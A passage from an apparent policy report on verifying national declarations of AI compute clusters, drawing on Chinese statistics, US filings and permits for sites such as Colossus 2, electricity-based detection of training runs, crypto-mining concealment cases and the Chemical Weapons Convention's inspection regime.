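| Entry on the form | What officials publish | Likely reason for the gap |
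|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Two totals, about 10% apart | Government may not know |
| Sites | The hubs, and a count of large facilities | Government withholds a list |
| Owners | Few details for individual sites | Government withholds returns |
| Chip types | No national breakdown | Government may know only in part |
| Training runs | An average utilization rate | Government probably does not know |
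| Military systems | No separate figure | Government withholds, and outsiders cannot check |

The missing list of sites would be the easiest gap to close. TechNode reports that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of June 2026, up from 42 clusters of that size at the end of 2025, according to the *Digital China* report. Officials could not have counted them without some kind of list. A single site at the threshold should have enough chips to be on it, unless each chip is about three times as fast as an H100. Beijing could share this list without collecting new data, but the list would miss clusters spread over several smaller sites.

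Declaring who owns the computing power is harder because China's Statistics Law, as quoted in the data agency's survey rules, forbids giving outsiders information that could identify a respondent or using it for anything but statistics. American law protects statistical returns in a similar way, and companies report more honestly when they trust that their answers will stay confidential. Beijing would therefore need a separate reporting requirement for a declaration, even where its statisticians already have the information.

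Information about chip types probably exists for the monitored centers, since a scheduling platform needs it to assign work. Officials would have to ask the other centers for it.

Declaring training runs would require an entirely new system. The closest existing record is a register of generative AI services, 988 of which had completed official filing by June 2026, according to People's Daily. It lists products offered to users, so it would not show internal models or failed runs.

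The survey rules do not name the armed forces among the respondents, so the army's own clusters may be missing from the data agency's returns. Defense manufacturers with secret designations must fill in the form under their public names, so their chips could be in the total without anyone outside the government recognizing them. Openness can also end quickly, as it did when China withdrew from the Top500 supercomputer ranking. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, said Chinese institutions took part enthusiastically until geopolitical tensions and American export controls made them stop.

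A declaration would also have to agree with the published total. If the sites on Beijing's list added up to 1,400 of the 2,185 EFLOPS, inspectors could ask which smaller centers, rented machines and older chips made up the other 785. Officials could answer that question more easily than they could support a general assurance that China has no hidden clusters, and inspectors could more easily test the answer.

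## What do filings, permits and contracts reveal about clusters in market economies?

For the largest American clusters, public records usually give the owner, the location and the power supply, and sometimes the number of chips. They seldom show how customers share the chips and almost never mention training runs. Companies and officials write these records for investors, regulators and neighbors, and no agency combines them into a list of clusters.

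One of the best-documented sites is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began building it in 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale. By the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data center by power and compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

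### The paper trail of Colossus 2

The public record of a cluster starts with land purchases. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*, an entry in an online directory, describes an $80 million investment in three parcels, with a large warehouse and 100 acres beside it. From this, outsiders could learn the site's address and owner. The entry also mentions plans for up to 350,000 GPUs, fewer than the site now has, and still describes the site as under construction.

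In May 2025 the city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025), reported that xAI had not yet made a final request for power at the new site, so the utility had not begun to study the effect on the grid. That month *XAI's second data center* (Hardiman, 2025) reported that xAI and the utility had discussed up to 1.1 gigawatts. The utility had been similarly open about xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1. Fortune (2025) quoted the utility's chief executive on two requests for 150 megawatts each, one of them still under review. In July, however, MLGW reported that it was supplying only about 0.5 megawatts to the new site, and it referred questions about Colossus 2's power to xAI.

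On August 1, 2025, the mayor of Southaven, Mississippi, wrote in a blog post that a former Duke Energy power plant about a mile from the site, across the state border, would probably supply it with power, according to Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor on xAI, more MLGW customers eligible for cutoff* (2025). xAI had bought the plant.

Gas turbines need air permits, which normally give their number and capacity. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, later sent xAI a formal notice that it intended to sue, alleging that the company had installed at least 27 turbines with 495 megawatts of capacity at the plant without the permits that federal law requires. Earthjustice also addressed the notice to an affiliate, MZX Tech LLC, so a search of state records for xAI's name alone might have missed the plant. The Decoder reports that the Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI's use of turbines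 violated federal law.

Permits had already proved a poor guide to the number of turbines on site at Colossus 1. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines there, but photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A satellite image from that October showed 12.

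Satellite images also supplied most of the dates for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) records land clearing in February 2025 and 121 chillers by September, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. By October 19 the turbines looked connected, and Epoch concluded that the first cluster had started up.

An official chip count came only in 2026, when SpaceX published its prospectus, known as an S-1. It described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 megawatts and a second of 110,000 newer GB300 processors using 220 megawatts. A further expansion would add at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 megawatts. The names are ambiguous because a GB200 unit contains two GPUs, so a reader could mistakenly double the count. The power figure rules that out, because 220,000 GPUs in the first cluster would get less than one kilowatt each, which is less than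 this GPU alone needs at full load.

On these figures, the clusters' servers draw about 830 megawatts, and Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment to reach its estimate of 946 megawatts in mid-2026. The images provide a separate check. The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 megawatts of computing equipment, and the turbines about 900. The images also indicated that SpaceX had carried out the expansion that the prospectus only proposed. The 440,000 chips equal about 1.1 million H100s, or 38 times the threshold in the reference case. One run using all of them at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

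The prospectus also helps show who uses the chips. The newsletter capefearadvisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two data-center clusters until May 2029, and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. One cluster is presumably Colossus 1, which has about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has rented all of it. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, the monthly payment would buy about 860,000. Subtracting Colossus 1 would leave 580,000, about half of Colossus 2's capacity in June. At $3 an hour, Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 would be about a quarter, and at $1.50 more than three-quarters. The contract identifies a major customer but not how much of Colossus 2 it uses.

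Ownership is also more complicated than the land records show. According to SpaceWar, SpaceX disclosed a compute lease worth about $20.2 billion with a firm run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX board member. Under such a lease, one company may own the chips while another operates them, so the form in the reference case has fields for both owner and operator.

### How Epoch estimates a site from outside

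Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its staff find candidate AI data centers through news reports, company announcements, social media and commercial databases. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data center in Ohio. They then look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

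Cooling equipment is the most useful evidence of a data center's power use because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. It multiplies this by the number of units, then divides by a factor that accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, which almost exactly matched the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document.

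Most estimates are less precise. Where Epoch could compare its model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An inspector could therefore use such an estimate to challenge a declaration of half a site's real power, but a declaration 20% too low would probably pass.

The method fails for some buildings. Epoch first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had misidentified the type of cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch also rarely has a chip count like SpaceX's, so it usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier and calculates the number from the site's power. The resulting chip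 count can be wrong even if the power estimate is right.

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten combined that share with a later world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and so understated the database's coverage. Epoch's June 2026 analysis, *Largest AI Data Center*, put coverage at 5.2 million of the 20.2 million, or 26%, at the end of March. Coverage reached 44% across 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% on December 3.

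The latest figure, 46%, is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales. If it is right, more than half of the world's AI compute is at sites that Epoch has not yet identified or analyzed. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A 50-megawatt site could hold more than the 29,000 H100-equivalents in the reference case.

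### What investors learn from an AI company

Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose their large financial obligations. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The public version followed on October 26. An amendment in early November put the company's purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that another amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

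These totals can be used to estimate the scale of Anthropic's computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. If all of it paid for rented chips, it would cover 2.7 million H100-equivalents for the year at $3 an hour each, or 5.4 million at $1.50. A declaration that showed Anthropic using 300,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to believe. But a total in dollars cannot confirm a chip count, show how much of a site Anthropic uses or reveal a training run. Investors mainly need to know whether Anthropic can pay its bills, and a list of training runs would also help its competitors.

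The total is only a rough guide even to future spending. Contractual conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of the original figure, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the figure also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

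Anthropic's suppliers sometimes disclose more about particular sites. A July filing by TeraWulf, a data-center company, describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, due for delivery in 2027 and 2028. From this, a foreign analyst can learn the location and approximate size of a future cluster at least a year before any chips arrive.

Debt documents can also reveal who owns the chips. Investors have set up a company that uses about $35 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The details are spread across four other companies' filings, so an analyst who read only Anthropic's accounts could miss much of the arrangement. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the chips would go to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and that the deal was meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet.

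Companies also have some choice over what they publish. SpaceX's draft prospectus gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two Colossus 2 clusters, but the published version omitted it, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. CoreWeave, a cloud company, issued a press release announcing a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but capefearadvisors could not find the deal in any of the company's SEC filings. Neither omission was necessarily improper.

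### Where the records run out

A private company has no duty to publish a prospectus, and xAI was private when its first Colossus 2 cluster started up in October 2025. Outsiders had to rely on Musk's posts and on estimates from images until SpaceX's prospectus appeared more than six months later. If SpaceX had not decided to sell shares, there might still be no official chip count.

Local governments often agree to keep a developer's plans confidential. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a company called Sharka LLC, which turned out to belong to Google. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued The Oregonian newspaper to avoid releasing figures on how much water Google's data centers used, because it considered the figures a trade secret. The city settled in December 2022 and released them, and they showed that Google had used more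 than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. State regulators also let utilities keep secret many terms of their contracts with large customers.

In the Netherlands, Meta also used a shell company, Polder Networks, to apply to build a data center in Zeewolde. Journalists and residents learned who was behind the projects in Midlothian and Zeewolde, but the known cases exclude any shell company whose backer was never identified. Shell companies would matter most if an agreement counted chips by controlling entity, as Baker and colleagues propose, because two sites controlled by the same company might appear to have different owners.

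A site that generates its own power leaves little trace in a utility's records. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that Colossus 2 has about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity of its own and no grid power. In July 2025, its utility account looked like that of an ordinary warehouse. The turbines were visible from above and polluted the air nearby, so neighbors and environmental groups had reason to investigate. A company that built in a remote area might attract less attention, but it would still need a gas supply and, legally, a permit.

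Secrecy is strictest for classified government computing. The National Security Agency's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, is well known, but the agency objected when a Salt Lake Tribune reporter asked the city for the site's water records. It argued that outsiders could use them to estimate the site's computing power. In 2014 a state records committee ordered the city to release the records anyway, though few classified sites depend on a city subject to such orders.

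More classified capacity is planned. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. It gave one total for its top-secret, secret and less restricted services, so outsiders cannot tell how much will be classified. The total capacity is about the same as that of Colossus 2 a year later. Public records would be about as little help to Beijing in checking whether an American declaration included the government's classified clusters as Chinese records are to Washington in checking for the PLA's.

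### A habit of publishing and a duty to declare

Most of what American companies disclose about clusters comes out when they sell shares, seek permits or compete for customers, and no one has to confirm that these records cover every site. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no comprehensive public database of data centers and that companies may choose which locations to disclose. Even the prospectus, the most formal of these records, has no official approval of its contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the usual warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Investors can sue over false statements, which makes SpaceX's chip count better evidence than a post by Musk. But the error or omission must matter to investors, and a missing cluster might not.

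Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as floor area, installed power and energy use to an EU database. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt, and operators do not have to report how many AI chips they have. The EU publishes totals for each country but keeps figures for individual sites confidential. European officials could therefore use the database to start preparing a declaration, but an outsider can learn more about a single site from an American air permit.

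A declaration would also need common definitions and dates, which voluntary records lack. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an operator or an owner of the hardware, even if no network connects them. The reference case is about clusters that could carry out a single run, so Epoch's list could not serve as the American declaration without changes. Epoch listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on November 27, 2026, and at 1,246 three days later. The site almost certainly did not grow by a third in that time. Epoch had updated its estimate, and a declaration that gave either figure might have looked false to someone using the other.

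Any foreign government can read American records for free. Chinese analysts would probably notice at once if Washington's declaration left out one of the American sites in Epoch's database. Declaring large commercial clusters would therefore give Beijing little new information, and Beijing might reasonably ask for more in return for its own list. Classified clusters, smaller commercial sites and training runs would be a more valuable offer, but they are what American companies and agencies most want to protect.

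Foreign analysts have fewer public documents to work with in China, but they can still estimate the size of its clusters. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and the supply of Chinese chips to estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. For Colossus 1, Epoch could also use regulatory filings. Huawei does not sell shares to the public, so analysts have no prospectus against which to check the chip count, and Chinese environmental groups have much less freedom to sue a company over its turbines.

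As in China, records could become scarcer once foreign inspectors relied on them. American companies might leave chip counts out of their filings and ask towns for stricter confidentiality. A legal duty would protect an agreement against this by requiring every operator to report on the same date and certify that its list was complete. The reporting order that Trump revoked in 2025 was a step toward such a duty.

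## Can electricity use reveal a training cluster?

Companies and governments can stop publishing records about a cluster, but it still needs electricity. A large cluster uses tens or hundreds of megawatts day and night, so anyone who reads its meter can tell that something big is running there. Identifying it as an AI cluster is much harder, and outsiders seldom see the readings.

### The size of the load

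An H100 chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need power. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kilowatt each, while Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The difference is mostly rounding, since the Nvidia data sheet that Koopmanschap and Barten relied on lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or nearly 1.3 per chip. That maximum excludes the building's cooling, but servers rarely draw it continuously, so 1.3 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable figure for the whole site. The 29,000 H100s in the reference case would then need about 38 megawatts.

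Scher and Thiergart estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so any fixed threshold in megawatts would soon be out of date. Chinese chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's estimates imply that computing equipment draws about 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and 2.1 at Huawei's data center in Horinger. A cluster at the reference case's threshold would therefore draw about 25 megawatts with Colossus 2's hardware and 61 with Huawei's. By pushing Chinese companies toward less efficient chips, American export controls may have made their clusters easier to detect.

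Even a large cluster is too small to detect in national electricity statistics. A cluster drawing 130 megawatts uses about 1.1 terawatt-hours a year. China's larger power producers generated 8,857 terawatt-hours in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cathay Pacific Haitong*, a summary of a brokerage report. At that pace, the cluster would use about 0.012% of the year's total. Growth in generation slowed from 7.9% in October to 2.7% in November, a change equal to the consumption of more than 400 such clusters. Data centers use 1.68% of China's electricity, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* (2026), and this cluster would use less than 1% of the data center total.

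A cluster would stand out more in local figures. The Guangzhou Statistics Bureau publishes the city's electricity use by industry, and in 2023 the water supply industry used about 0.93 terawatt-hours, less than the cluster would. A sudden rise of that size in one industry would be obvious but would not identify the company responsible. To find the cluster, an inspector would need readings from its own meter or the substation that supplies it.

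### The shape of the load

Offices and shops use much more electricity by day than by night, but training runs continue for weeks without a break. Engineers measure how steady a customer's demand is by its load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) gives a load factor of 98.7% for a modeled day of training and 92.3% for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Inference varies more because people send fewer requests at night. At the site simulated in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), requests rise after 9 a.m. and fall after 10 p.m.

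Real fleets mix training with other work. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied 185 days of records from 155,410 Alibaba GPUs. The records contained no power readings, so Li estimated the load from the chips' hourly activity. The estimated load averaged about 56 megawatts and varied by only about 6% within a typical day, although the fleet handled training, inference and software development. A steady load is therefore poor evidence that a site is training a model.

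The Alibaba fleet also shows that chip counts estimated from power use can be badly wrong. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 56 megawatts would imply about 43,000 chips, only about a quarter of the real number. Many of the chips were probably weaker than an H100 or only lightly used.

Hourly readings miss a more distinctive pattern. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated a site that had declared inference but might be running a large training job, with smaller jobs in the background. Their program, which tracked the rhythm as it drifted, detected at least 96% of the training runs in five-minute recordings, with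 false alarms in 1% of the recordings without one.

They also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training. The most effective concealed up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to learn equally well.

These are strong results for such a simple instrument, but they come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms. The meter must also take at least two readings a second, while utilities usually record one every 15 minutes or every hour, so inspectors would have to install their own meter at a site they already knew about. The method could therefore help check the list of runs but would not find an unlisted cluster.

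### Other customers with steady loads

Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. The estimate is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. Most of these data centers were not built to train frontier models.

Different industries can even use the same site in turn. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), by the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), describes two cryptocurrency mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas. Each may need up to 500 megawatts. Their monthly electricity bills could look much like the smelter's.

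These look-alikes make a search by electricity use alone inefficient. Suppose a province has 200 customers with steady loads above 30 megawatts, one of which is an undeclared cluster. A test that flags 95% of clusters and 10% of other customers would flag about 21 customers, about 20 of them wrongly.

Other clues can shorten that list. Deliveries of raw material by the trainload suggest a smelter. Cryptocurrency miners often shut down when electricity is expensive. The Texas grid operator has enrolled up to 1,530 megawatts of large customers, many of them miners, in a program to reduce their use at peak times. Li estimated, by contrast, that Alibaba could immediately cut only about 6% of its fleet's load by stopping low-priority work. A site whose electricity use repeatedly drops close to zero on hot afternoons is therefore more likely to be a cryptocurrency mine than a training cluster.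 Ordinary data centers are the hardest to rule out, because their buildings, customers and daily patterns can resemble those of an AI cluster.

### Who holds the readings

Three state-owned companies run most of China's grid. State Grid covers most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid covers five southern provinces. Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government, supplies the area around Hohhot, including Horinger. The National Energy Administration regulates the industry and publishes monthly national totals of electricity use for broad sectors.

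Chinese officials can see electricity use in much finer detail than the public can. The Pingdingshan government (2025) issued a form requiring companies that applied for local support to list their electricity use for every month since January 2024, to the nearest kilowatt-hour. *Research on Multi-scenario Application of Power Data Mining for Digital Government*, by Qin, Guo and colleagues, describes research by State Grid staff in Henan, Pingdingshan's province, on ways to use power data in government.

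About 3,000 utilities in the United States hold the customer records, while regional grid operators have data on substations and on customers waiting for a connection. New York's operator has required large sites to submit data since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). By December 2025, the Texas operator was tracking requests for 226 gigawatts of large loads, about 73% of it for data centers. Individual customers' records are mostly confidential, and Truthout reports that data on the larger mines is often in private contracts with utilities.

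| Holder | What it publishes | What a treaty body would have to request |
|---|---|---|
| China's grid companies | Mostly company-wide and regional totals | Every large connection, with the customer's name and meter readings |
| China's National Energy Administration | National use by broad sector | Records of power plants that companies run for themselves |
| American utilities | Total sales and numbers of customers | Every large connection, with the customer's name and meter readings |
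| American grid operators | Regional demand and totals of connection requests | Substation loads and the companies behind the requests |
| EIA | Hourly regional demand and output of nearly every power plant | A compulsory survey of large consumers |

Beijing could collect electricity records much faster than Washington, since a single order to three grid companies would cover nearly the whole country. The American government would have to compel thousands of companies, many privately owned. But an American utility usually has different owners from the cluster it supplies, so it has little reason to falsify a bill for its customer. In China, the state would own the grid company and might also own the cluster.

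A treaty body could check either country's records for consistency, because the electricity leaving a substation must equal what its customers use plus a small loss in the wires. If a substation supplied 300 megawatts and the bills accounted for only 170, someone would have to explain the missing 130. A government could falsify both the substation records and the bills, but more people would then have to keep the secret.

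*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes electricity data as less sensitive than other intelligence sources and therefore easier to share with inspectors. This is plausible for commercial sites but doubtful for secret ones. The National Security Agency objected even to the release of its Utah site's water records, and electricity records would reveal more about the site's computing power.

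### Mining under China's ban

Cryptocurrency mining is a useful test of these records, because miners also run large numbers of chips around the clock and have often had reasons to hide. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021 and ordered an end to mining. That September, the state planning agency and other bodies told local officials to analyze abnormal electricity use and inspect data centers with high power use. Later that year, the government planned to charge miners punitive electricity prices, according to Singapore Management University's *China rectifies mining of cryptocurrency*.

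Officials found cryptocurrency miners, but it is unclear how much the power records helped. The miners they identified in Jiangsu used about 0.01% of the province's electricity, according to Fortune (2021). That is too little to show up in provincial totals, so officials must have used individual customers' records or other evidence, such as internet traffic.

Much of China's Bitcoin mining seems to have survived the ban. The Congressional Research Service cites a University of Cambridge index that located 21% of the world's Bitcoin mining in China in December 2021, several months after the ban. The index put the whole network's average demand in 2022 at 12.3 gigawatts. If China still had a 21% share, its miners were using about 2.6 gigawatts, the same as 20 clusters of 130 megawatts each. The location data are rough because miners can disguise where they are. But even if the true figure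 were half that, a government with access to every meter would have missed or tolerated a very large load. Miners can hide more easily than AI developers, because they can spread their machines over many small sites without slowing them down.

The best-documented case of concealment predates the 2021 ban and took place in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, a smaller city than the Fuzhou in Fujian. Around the end of 2017, its Party secretary, Xiao Yi, helped arrange a deal between a local company and Genesis Mining, a foreign mining firm. The deal was for "supercomputing" data centers worth more than $1.6 billion, according to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021). The city's announcement did not mention cryptocurrency.

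Beijing began discouraging mining in 2018, but the company kept mining. The South China Morning Post, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the company ran 160,000 mining machines between 2017 and 2020 and used 10% of the city's electricity. According to China Daily, Xiao promoted the company as a "big data" and "cloud computing" business and told it to put on a show when other officials visited. Silicon UK's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption*, also citing CCTV, reports that Xiao asked government departments to fabricate statistics to hide the company's power use.

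In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking bribes of about 125 million yuan ($17 million) (Cao, *Former adviser jailed for bribery*, 2023). He also received six years for abuse of power. The court found that he had illegally given miners financial and electricity-related support between 2017 and 2021 (Shen, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison*, 2023). The allegation about fabricated statistics is less certain than the conviction because it comes from CCTV's documentary, which presented Xiao as a warning to other officials.

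If the allegation is true, a city government deliberately left a tenth of its electricity use out of the statistics it reported to its superiors. The local grid company presumably still knew the real figure, because it had to bill for the power. A treaty body should therefore ask for a grid company's meter and billing records instead of a city's statistics.

The Block's account also suggests that a business dispute did more than electricity data to expose the mine. The local company stopped paying Genesis Mining in 2018, and Genesis sued for the return of 560,000 GPUs and about 60,000 other machines. Genesis also asked the German embassy for help, and the case eventually reached China's Supreme Court, drawing attention to what the local company was really doing.

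Utilities investigate electricity use more closely when they are losing money. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises linked to illegal cryptocurrency mining, according to DW, after miners had stolen more than $1 billion worth of electricity. A company that ran an undeclared cluster and paid its bills would not give the utility this reason to investigate.

### Mining without a reporting duty

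American cryptocurrency miners were mostly operating legally, yet the government still struggled to count them. By January 2024 EIA had identified 137 mines, mainly through trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' letters to members of Congress. It could estimate the maximum power of 101 of them, a total of 10,275 megawatts, but had both the location and the capacity of only 52. Its estimate of Bitcoin miners' total electricity consumption in 2023 ranged from 25 to 91 terawatt-hours.

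EIA's regular surveys, which cover the output of nearly every American power plant, helped in a few cases. They showed output rising sharply from 2021 at five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where cryptocurrency miners had set up, with more of the electricity used on site. The same surveys could help reveal AI clusters that generate their own power, as Colossus 2 does.

EIA wanted better data, so it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use every month from February to July 2024. It used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual period for public comment. Mining companies sued, and on March 1 the agency withdrew the survey as part of its negotiations with them. According to the Congressional Research Service, by April 2026 it had not tried again to survey miners, but it had begun three voluntary pilot studies of data centers' energy use and planned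 to follow them with a compulsory survey.

Federal law already allows EIA to demand information from large energy consumers, so the agency's failure probably resulted more from procedure than from a lack of legal power. Congress could avoid a repeat by writing the reporting duty into the law implementing an agreement. China's problem in Fuzhou would be harder to fix by legislation, because the officials responsible for enforcing the rules were breaking them. Outsiders also learned of EIA's failure within weeks, whereas most of the Fuzhou story emerged only after Beijing had decided to prosecute.

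### Comparing a meter with a declaration

Electricity use alone can rule out a large training run more easily than it can prove one. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s operating at 40% of peak speed takes 2.9 million chip-days and, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip, would use about 90 gigawatt-hours. With hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, running at 60% of peak speed, the figure would fall to about 40 gigawatt-hours. A site that used only 20 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have completed such a run unless its chips were far more efficient still. A site that used 200 might have trained a frontier model, but it might also have mined Bitcoin or made aluminum.

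A declaration makes the same reading much more informative because it gives inspectors a specific claim to test. The invented site in Inner Mongolia declared one 100-day run on a 50-megawatt supply, which could deliver at most 120 gigawatt-hours in that time. If the meter recorded only 40 gigawatt-hours, the run was smaller than declared or took place elsewhere. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that idle AI equipment draws roughly 20% to 25% of full power. If the operator declared the chips idle for the next 100 days, the load should therefore fall to about 12 megawatts. If it stayed near 50, inspectors would have good reason to suspect a hidden use.

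Finding an undeclared site requires evidence beyond electricity use. Inspectors could check the 21 suspects in the invented province against the industries registered on their accounts, chip suppliers' shipments and satellite images of cooling equipment. If these checks cleared 19 of the 20 innocent customers and kept the real cluster on the list, only two suspects would remain. Inspectors would then have strong grounds to request a challenge inspection of both, and could tell within minutes of entering whether a site held AI chips or an aluminum smelter.

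## How well have state-led economies declared their chemical industries?

As far as outsiders can tell, China and other state-led economies have declared their civilian chemical plants fairly reliably, but several governments have hidden military programs from the same inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 members to declare any military programs and to report on their chemical industries every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). China, Russia and the United States are all members, so their conduct is the closest available guide to how rival states would declare compute.

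### What members must declare

The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone makes or keeps it to harm people. Inspectors cannot check the purpose of every chemical, so routine reporting depends on three lists, known as schedules. According to UK government guidance for companies (2016), the schedules roughly reflect a chemical's commercial use and its relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin, which have almost no other use. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into inks and dyes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

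Members must also declare large plants that have never made a listed chemical. According to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the treaty's detailed rules, a site must be declared if it produced more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The limit falls to 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in nerve and blister agents. According to the UK guidance, these plants matter because their equipment is so versatile. A size threshold for AI clusters follows the same logic, since a cluster matters for what it could train, regardless of its current use.

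The limits for inspection differ by class. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, gives the limits for Schedule 2. The numbers of sites and inspections come from the OPCW's report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Class of site | Yearly output that opens a site to inspection | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared facility | 28 | 11 (39%) |
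| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other chemical plants | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

A national authority in each country, usually an office in a ministry, collects declarations from companies and sends them to The Hague. Declarations of past activities are due by March 31. Before each year begins, members also declare the work they plan to do with listed chemicals, much as an AI agreement might require notice of planned training runs.

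On routine inspections, OPCW staff check that a plant's declaration is accurate and its activities are legal. They give 48 hours' notice at Schedule 2 sites and five days' notice at Schedule 3 sites and other plants, where they normally have 24 hours to look around and read the records.

These visits cover only declared sites. To check whether a declaration is complete, any member can request a challenge inspection at any place on another member's territory. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

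The inspected state can then use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The treaty lets it remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether listed substances are present. An inspector can check a chemical plant without using its computers, while at a data center the same rule would let an inspector count the chips but not check what they had been used for.

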